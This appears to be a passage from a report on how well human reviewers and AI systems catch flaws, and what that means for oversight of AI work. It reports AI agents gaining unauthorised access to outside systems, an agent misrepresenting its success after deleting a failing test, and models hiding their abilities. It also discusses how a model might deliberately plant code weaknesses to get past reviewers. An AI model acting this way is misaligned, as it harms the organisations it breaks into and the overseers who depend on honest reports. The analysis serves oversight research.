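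*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a less similar pair, which gave a better estimate. The pair was a conventional code analyser sold by Snyk, the researchers' employer, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a set of web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities, Snyk's analyser found 89 and Claude Code found 85. Both found 73 of the same ones, which gives an estimated total of 104.

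### An AI model as judge

Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reports in SecPRBench, including its own. Yang and colleagues checked its judgments by having another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the same reports. The two agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. Opus 5.5 counted only one more success overall among its own reports than Sonnet 4.6 did, so there is little sign that it favoured them.

The researchers also checked 50 verdicts by hand, with some help from a language model. They agreed with the judges in all 25 cases where the two judges agreed, and sided with Opus 5.5 in 21 of the 25 cases where the judges differed. These results are reassuring, but two models from one company could share a bias, and 25 is a small sample. If the judges were wrong in 11% of the cases where they agreed, a sample of 25 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

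A bigger gap is that SecPRBench doesn't measure precision. The models averaged between 1.6 and 3.6 findings per change. When Claude Opus 5.5 ran inside a security tool that Anthropic provides, its recall rose from 74% to 82% on the changes the tool completed, but its findings rose from 2.5 to 8.4 per change. The tool also caught six of the flaws that all eight models had missed, but a maintainer would have had to read through reports of 14 to 32 findings each to learn about them.

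### Concerns that people raised about instruction files

An instruction file is a plain-language document, often named AGENTS.md, with instructions for how AI coding agents should behave in a project. It might list the commands to run or the folders to leave alone. Agents follow these instructions, but no compiler or test suite can check whether they are right. One such file included an instruction to build a program with a version of the Go language that didn't exist yet.

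In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 2,870 proposed changes that modified these files. Only 28% received a substantive comment about the instructions. To build a test for AI reviewers, the researchers checked human reviewers' concerns against the project's code and documentation, and looked at how the change's author had responded. They dropped 25 concerns as mistaken and kept 1,962. The test used 1,912 of these, from the 446 changes they could restore to their state at the time of review.

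They sorted the concerns into 16 kinds. The table shows seven, with the best result any single AI reviewer achieved on each.

| Kind of concern | What the human reviewer asked | Number | Most found by one AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Is a rule, command or example missing? | 648 | 27 (4%) |
| Factual accuracy | Is a statement about the project wrong? | 199 | 10 (5%) |
| Low value | Does this line do anything useful? | 146 | 1 (1%) |
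| Executability | Will this command or link fail? | 134 | 9 (7%) |
| Overreach | Should this rule exist at all? | 98 | 5 (5%) |
| Security | Could this make an agent do something unsafe? | 38 | 1 (3%) |
| Fabrication | Did this file or practice ever exist here? | 38 | 0 (0%) |

A third of the concerns were about something missing, and only 2% were about security.

The researchers tested three AI products with access to each project's full code. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, recovered 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2%, and OpenAI's Codex 1.3%. Together they recovered 6.9%. Two people scored the reviews. To count a concern as found, a judge had to quote a passage from the AI's review that raised the same concern in the same direction. The AI could use different words or suggest a different remedy, but it got no credit for describing the faulty line neutrally. A second, stricter round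 of judging lowered the three scores only slightly.

Some of the AI reviews were clearly bad. OpenCode praised one file for its correct folder structure, although a human reviewer had pointed out that the file mentioned a folder that didn't exist. Another of the study's examples is less convincing. Two products gave Java 25 as the latest long-term support version, after a human had confirmed that it was Java 21. Yang, He and Zhou call this a fabrication, but Java 25 became a long-term support version in September 2025, so the products may have used newer information to review an older change.

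The low scores may be only partly due to a lack of ability. The researchers used each product's standard review command, and asking the products to concentrate on the instructions might have helped. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and didn't engage with the instructions. The models were also older than most of those in SecPRBench.

It is also unclear how many of these concerns a second human reviewer would have raised. One maintainer objected to a file with "I don't think this does anything useful", and a colleague could reasonably have disagreed. The AI's 4% would look dreadful if another person who knew the project raised 60% of the concerns, but much less so if that person raised only 10%.

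### Why each set favours one side

Neither benchmark measures the ability of the original human reviewers. As a group, they would score 0% on SecPRBench, because it contains only flaws they let through, and 100% on the instruction-file set, because it contains only concerns they raised.

This can distort a comparison. Suppose some code changes contain 100 flaws. People catch 50 and an AI catches 50, including 25 that both catch.

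| Flaws in the ground truth | Human recall | AI recall |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 that people missed | 0% | 50% |
| The 50 that people caught | 100% | 50% |
| All 100 | 50% | 50% |

The two are equally good, but the AI appears far better in the top row and far worse in the middle one.

The AI scores in the real benchmarks also differ greatly, and the choice of ground truth alone doesn't explain the gap. The tasks have little in common. In SecPRBench, the AI reviewer has to find one vulnerability in a change to a program, while in the other study it has to find an average of four concerns about a piece of prose, many of them matters of judgement. A model could be excellent at one task and poor at the other, so the 78% and the 4% can't be compared directly.

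The effect of the ground truth is easier to see in studies where people and AI looked at the same code. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search 20 whole projects for bugs and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs, and only 6.7% of its findings matched a bug on the maintainers' list. The low match rate probably understates the agent's accuracy, because a panel of AI models judged about 85% of a sample of findings from nine models to be real bugs, and a human grader mostly agreed.

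The agent's findings can also be treated as the ground truth. If 85% of the findings in that run were real, maintainers had fixed only about 8% of the real bugs the agent found. They may have known about some of the others and left them unfixed, so 8% isn't a fair measure of what they noticed. The agent's 20.8% has a similar weakness, since it depends on which bugs maintainers chose to fix.

The same reversal appears in code review with an older model. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, found that ChatGPT-4 Turbo made only 10% of the 447 suggestions that human reviewers had made. It also made 1,189 comments that matched none of theirs, and about 40% of the ones the researchers checked were meaningful. At that rate, about 475 of the 1,189 were meaningful. Adding these to the ground truth would raise the model's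 recall from 10% to about 56% and lower the human reviewers' from 100% to about 48%.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would use one set of changes, gather flaws from every available source, and score people and AI by the same rule. The closest published study of real projects is CRBugBench, the benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. Its public part contains 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half, people found it afterwards. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

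All ten models in the main comparison did better on the bugs that human reviewers had caught than on the ones they had missed. AI reviewers therefore seem able to find the kinds of ordinary code bugs that people notice. Bugs that people miss also tend to be harder for AI, although the two groups of bugs may differ in other ways.

The overall scores are much less informative. The agent caught 71.9% of the bugs and human reviewers caught 50%, but the human score is 50% only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. With 800 caught bugs and 200 missed ones, people would have scored 80% and the agent about 77%. People would score higher than the agent in any mix where they had caught more than about 76% of the bugs, and nobody knows the true mix. CRBugBench also leaves out bugs that only AI has found.

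*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does include problems that only AI had found. For 200 code changes, it combines 391 comments from human reviews with 1,114 from AI reviews, and 80 engineers checked the results. The original reviewers had therefore raised only 26% of the problems in the benchmark. But the AI comments came from six models, each run in two systems, while the human comments came from a single round of ordinary review. Because AI had so many more attempts at finding problems, the benchmark would favour it even if each model were no better than a person.

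Listing every flaw may be impossible. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeReviewBench* that experts reviewed the same 50 changes several times and found real problems that the previous pass had missed, with no sign that the list was nearly complete. Snyk's earlier benchmark had used its own analyser's findings as ground truth, so Tal and colleagues replaced these with a list of vulnerabilities they had checked by hand. AI tools still found at least seven real vulnerabilities that weren't on the list.

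An incomplete list of problems matters less if it wasn't based on what either the human or the AI reviewers found. Tufano and colleagues' experiment came close to this by using planted problems, and people did slightly better than GPT-4. However, the programs were small and the problems were mostly about maintenance.

SecPRBench could provide a harder test if security experts who had never seen the changes reviewed them under the same conditions as the models. Earlier reviewers had let all of these flaws through, but the new reviewers could score anything from 0% to 100%. Judges would need to assess the human and model reports without knowing who wrote them, and count false alarms as well as flaws found. The test would also need several human reviewers and several runs of each model. When the PROBE researchers ran two models repeatedly, only about 60% of the findings were the same from one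 run to the next.

Half of SecPRBench's 265 changes are 173 lines or shorter. If each change took an expert an hour, one person would need nearly seven working weeks to get through them all.

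## What the cases imply for oversight that relies on people noticing subtle flaws

AI companies already rely on people to check AI work, without having waited for such a test. In these oversight schemes, people check an AI system's work, alone or with AI help, before anyone relies on it. Experts overlooked a serious flaw in OpenBSD for 27 years, so it seems reasonable to worry that people in these schemes could miss serious flaws too. How far the comparison holds depends on what those people are doing.

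### What people do in oversight schemes

The most familiar oversight job for people is the final review of AI-written code. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. At Anthropic, the share is more than 80% of merged code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. An automated reviewer checks Anthropic's code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged, but people remain responsible for approvals, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes among its "blocking interventions", a group of safeguards that also includes sandboxes.

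Some reviewers judge criticism that an AI has produced. At Anthropic, AI models scan records of what AI agents have done inside the company and pick out about 50 runs a week for researchers to read, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The researchers only have to decide whether the suspicion is justified, without finding the suspicious runs themselves.

Human judgments are also the standard for scoring automated checkers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had people label records of AI agents' work by whether the agent had misbehaved, then tested whether AI auditors could pick out the same cases. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models.

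None of these figures measures what share of the flaws the people involved caught. Google's 75% would be the same whether its reviewers caught every flaw or none, and 50 runs a week measures their workload.

METR's outside review of Anthropic's risk report doesn't fill this gap, because the reviewers worked solely from that report and so didn't test what Anthropic's human reviewers notice. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards.

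### From old flaws to a prediction

Without a measured recall, people may be tempted to use the old flaws as a substitute. The argument goes like this:

1. Experts had years to find serious flaws in widely used software, and they missed them.
2. People who check AI work have much less time for each piece of it.
3. So they will miss even more.

The first step is true of at least some of the cases, and the second is usually true. But the conclusion compares two miss rates, and we can't work out either one from the old flaws. Suppose the reviewers of AI work catch half as large a share of flaws as the experts did. They would catch 45% if the experts caught 90%, and 15% if the experts caught 30%. A list of flaws that lasted 20 years is consistent with either case.

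The long-missed flaws show that an oversight scheme isn't safe if it relies on people never missing a serious flaw. Most schemes can tolerate some misses, but for those the miss rate matters. Applying these cases to AI oversight assumes that checking AI work is much like reading old code, but the two differ in several ways that could make the miss rate higher or lower.

### Whether anyone was looking

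Some of the old flaws survived in code that hardly anyone was examining for security, such as OpenSSL's routines for rarely used file formats. A reviewer in an oversight scheme has a particular piece of work to check and usually knows what to look for. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, simply telling reviewers to look for security problems greatly increased the share they found. Assigned reviewers would therefore probably miss less than the old flaws suggest.

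It also weakens the second step of the argument. OpenBSD's auditors had 25 years, far more time than a developer who has an hour to check one change. But they had a whole operating system to read, and may have spent less than an hour in total on some old files.

The advantage disappears if nobody looks at the work. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) that led to the discovery of three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across that set while gathering material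 for METR and found a fourth incident in it.

The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic didn't notice any of these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. The objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that people are bad at recognising such incidents, because the main problem seems to have been that nobody had looked. Breaking into a real company's systems is also not a subtle flaw.

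Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed about 77 working years. With this much material, people can look closely only at what software selects for them, so their ability to catch problems matters only for that selection.

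Suppose software scans half of an AI system's work and flags 60% of the problems there, and people recognise 90% of the flagged problems. The scheme then catches 27% of all problems (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9). Perfect reviewers would raise that to only 30%, whereas scanning all of the work would raise it to 54%.

### Checking a claim is easier than searching

Someone checking a claimed flaw already has a location and an explanation, and sometimes a test that crashes the program, so they don't have to decide where to look or imagine what could go wrong. The reviewers who missed the old flaws had to do both, if they were looking for flaws at all. A person who judges an AI's criticism is checking a claim, so this difference also favours oversight.

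The largest public example of people checking claims comes from Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals up to 22 May 2026 that the software security company Echo compiled.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities from the model | 23,019 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 |
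| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reports that maintainers received | 1,596 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 |
| Fixes in the projects' own code | 97 |
| Published security advisories | 88 |

The firms confirmed 90.8% of the candidates they reviewed, which is the model's precision on that group. Echo cautions that these 1,900 candidates were unlikely to be a random selection, so they may have been the most promising ones. The model's overall precision would be 7.5% if none of the other 21,119 were real and 99.2% if all of them were. The true value is probably well inside that range, but the published figures don't narrow it.

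These numbers can't be used to calculate human recall because they leave out the flaws that the projects' developers had caught. The 90.8% figure also doesn't show how accurately the outside firms checked reports. Measuring that would require giving the firms a mixture of reports already known to be real or false and counting how many they judged correctly.

The numbers do show a shortage of people. The firms had reviewed only about 8% of the candidates. Reviewing the rest at an hour each would take one person more than ten working years, and that may be too low an estimate, since curl's security team needed several hours for five reports. Anthropic had confirmed further flaws by hand but hadn't sent them to maintainers, because its staff and partners couldn't handle more. In April, Carlini and colleagues had written that it might eventually have to relax its requirement for human review,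 and had promised to announce any such change.

### Agreeing with a claim too easily

Checking a claim can go wrong if the checker accepts too much of it. Carlini and colleagues report that expert contractors agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity ratings for its findings in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. This looks like strong support for the model's judgement, but the contractors may have accepted too much of what the reports said.

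The model's severity ratings were much less reliable for 27 of the published flaws that had received CVE numbers. Independent scorers and the affected maintainers agreed with the model on only 13, or 48%. The model had overstated the severity of 13 others and understated the severity of one. It had rated eight flaws as critical, and only one kept that rating.

The model gave its highest severity rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing long-running tasks. The maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical, and an outside security firm rated it high. The maintainers, who knew most about how the program is used, settled on medium.

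The drop from 89% to 48% doesn't prove that the contractors were careless, because the two sets of flaws are different and may have been rated on different scales. But if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, some of their agreement could have come from trusting it. Severity also depends on facts about a program's users that a contractor may not be able to learn from the code.

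Some claims are harder for an overseer to check than others. A claim that a certain file crashes a program requires little trust, because the overseer can run the file. A claim that a flaw is harmless, or that an AI agent had a good reason for an unusual action, may take nearly as much knowledge to check as to make. Wrongly accepting a claim can also do damage. If curl's maintainers had accepted one report they received, its proposed fix would have introduced a vulnerability.

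Checkers also can't confirm a flaw that nobody has reported. If an AI lists 60 of the 100 flaws in a program and people correctly accept 95% of those, together they catch 57. More careful checking could add only three. Someone or something still has to search for the other 40.

### Flaws that somebody intended

As far as anyone knows, all the old flaws in these cases were accidents. According to thezvi, the part of Anthropic's report on deliberate harm leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, and covers eight ways a model could intentionally cause a catastrophe. One is to hide a weakness in code to help a later model.

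An accidental flaw can turn up anywhere, including where reviewers look most carefully, but someone who plants a flaw on purpose can design it to get past them. A reviewer who catches 60% of accidental flaws would therefore probably catch a smaller share of deliberate ones, though the old cases don't show how much smaller.

However, a deliberate flaw may leave more evidence outside the code than an accidental one. The programmer who broke a counter in the Linux kernel in 2006 did so by accident, so there was no plan to discover. An AI system that intends harm may have to plan it, and many current systems write out their reasoning, where the plan might be visible. Anthropic argues that its models are poor at hiding such plans and that a model that kept trying would get caught at least once.

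The arithmetic is the same as for repeated review. If overseers have an independent 20% chance of noticing each attempt, they will notice at least one of ten attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), and one catch might be enough to make the company withdraw the model. So a 20% detection rate, which would be very poor for an auditor, might be acceptable in a scheme designed to catch a model that keeps trying, unless a single attempt is enough to cause the harm.

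The calculation also depends on whether people who notice an attempt would recognise it as one. thezvi doubts that an attempt at serious harm would stand out from the lesser misbehaviour that companies already see and tolerate. If overseers have learned to dismiss one kind of odd behaviour, they may dismiss it all ten times. The chances of catching each attempt would then be far from independent, and overseers would be hardly more likely to catch at least one of ten attempts than to catch a single attempt.

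### How rare the problems are

In *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, only about one change in 650 was vulnerable, but some problems in AI work are much more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work.

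Problems like that are frequent enough to make oversight slightly easier, since a reviewer who sees one in every 50 sessions has more reason to stay alert than one who sees a vulnerability in every 650 changes. Deliberate sabotage is presumably far rarer than either, so a reviewer could work for years without seeing a case and might not take the first one seriously.

Rarity also affects how many false alarms people have to read. In Hall and Thompson's test, the strongest AI auditors caught around 80% of the runs in which an agent had hidden its real abilities, and wrongly flagged 5% of the runs in which it had not. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 pieces of work.

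| How common the problem is | Real problems | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 1 in 650 | about 15 | about 12 | about 499 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.8 | about 500 | 0.2% |

The auditor is equally good in every row, but the job of the person reading its alarms changes greatly. The firms that checked Mythos Preview's candidates found that 90.8% were real, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have been right that often. In the bottom row, someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.8% of the time but would miss the only real case.

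Careful reviewers could avoid both mistakes, but repeated false alarms get them into the habit of dismissing reports. After 400 in a row, a reviewer needs some discipline to read the next report fairly. It is therefore risky to apply the 90.8% figure to people who monitor AI agents, even though both groups check an AI's claims.

Hall and Thompson found that false alarms increased as they tried to catch a larger share of the problems. They conclude that the auditors they tested don't seem suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. But they consider them extremely useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is, because this doesn't require catching each instance.

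### What help from AI adds

Most people who missed the old flaws had no AI help, while overseers today usually have it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early OpenAI test of how much this helps. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. To know where the flaws were, they had contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had just found it during a review.

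CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers OpenAI paid to check the code. On code with mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, people judging the reviews preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so in that experiment they mainly improved precision.

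CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. As with the old software flaws, there is no count of the errors people did catch, so these misses can't be used to calculate the share they caught.

The code samples were short, and the researchers focused on errors that a reviewer could point to in one place. Flaws like the one in Firefox's caption code, which depended on distant parts of the browser, would have been a much harder test. Tufano and colleagues' experiment, later the same year, was less encouraging because GPT-4's comments didn't help reviewers find a larger share of the planted problems.

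AI models have since become much better at finding flaws, but people now also use them on material that nobody could read in full. In 2026 METR investigated how a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of words or word fragments long. METR used AI models to do much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000.

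They warned that these models were often unreliable and might have made errors that nobody caught. In the warnings Hall and Thompson quote, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is said to have often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. A human reviewer could make the same mistake after reading an agent's explanation of its own behaviour, but a person who reads only the model's summary is much less likely to notice that the model has made it.

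Models used as auditors also sometimes refuse the task, as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 both did when Hall and Thompson asked them to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect that different instructions would have worked, but they kept the original instructions so that their results would be comparable with METR's.

Overseers with help from AI will probably catch more flaws than unaided reviewers did, particularly when a model can point to a flaw and supply a test that proves it. The gain is less certain when a model finds no flaws, because people can't confirm that there are none without searching for themselves. The help is worth even less when the AI checking the work has the same blind spots as the AI that did it.

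### Measuring people properly

These differences have opposing effects, and nobody knows how large most of them are. Finding out what overseers would catch requires testing them on the job they will do. Researchers call the result a human baseline when they compare an AI system or a safeguard against it.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) checked 115 published human baselines against a checklist they had developed. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. Their recommendations include choosing people who represent the group of interest, giving people and AI comparable tasks and instructions, and reporting the uncertainty in the results.

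In a test of overseers, volunteers who have never seen a program aren't a good substitute for its maintainers. An AI model that gets the whole code base and an instruction to look for vulnerabilities has an unfair advantage over a person who gets a diff and no instruction. If an expert finds 25 of 50 flaws, the 95% range for their recall on similar flaws is roughly 36% to 64%. Adding experts who review the same 50 flaws wouldn't narrow that range much, because those flaws might be unusually easy or hard.

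The people who label the data need testing as well. In METR's dataset, human labels serve as the ground truth, so any misbehaviour the labellers missed counts as innocent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs contain misbehaviour, and the labellers recognise 80 of them. One AI auditor catches 72 of those 80 and 18 of the 20 that the labellers missed. Another also catches 72 of the 80, but none of the 20. Each also wrongly flags 27 of the 900 runs without misbehaviour.

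| AI auditor | True recall | Recall against the human labels | False-alarm rate against the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices what people missed | 90% | 90% | 4.9% |
| Misses everything people missed | 72% | 90% | 2.9% |

The worse auditor scores better because its measured recall is the same as the other's and it appears to raise fewer false alarms. A company choosing on these results would pick the auditor that finds nothing its own staff can't see.

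Scientific peer review also relies on experts noticing subtle errors. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human reviewer's report, which would look poor without the comparison to a second human reviewer, who raised 25.8%. Most of the points that only one person raised were probably not mistakes, since the scientists judged about 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct. The 27.1% and 25.8% figures measure overlap between reviewers because nobody has a list of every real fault in the 82 papers. If reviewers all looked for the same things, the overlap would imply that a human reviewer finds about a quarter of the faults.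 But journals often choose reviewers with different specialties, which would reduce the overlap and make each reviewer look less observant than they are.
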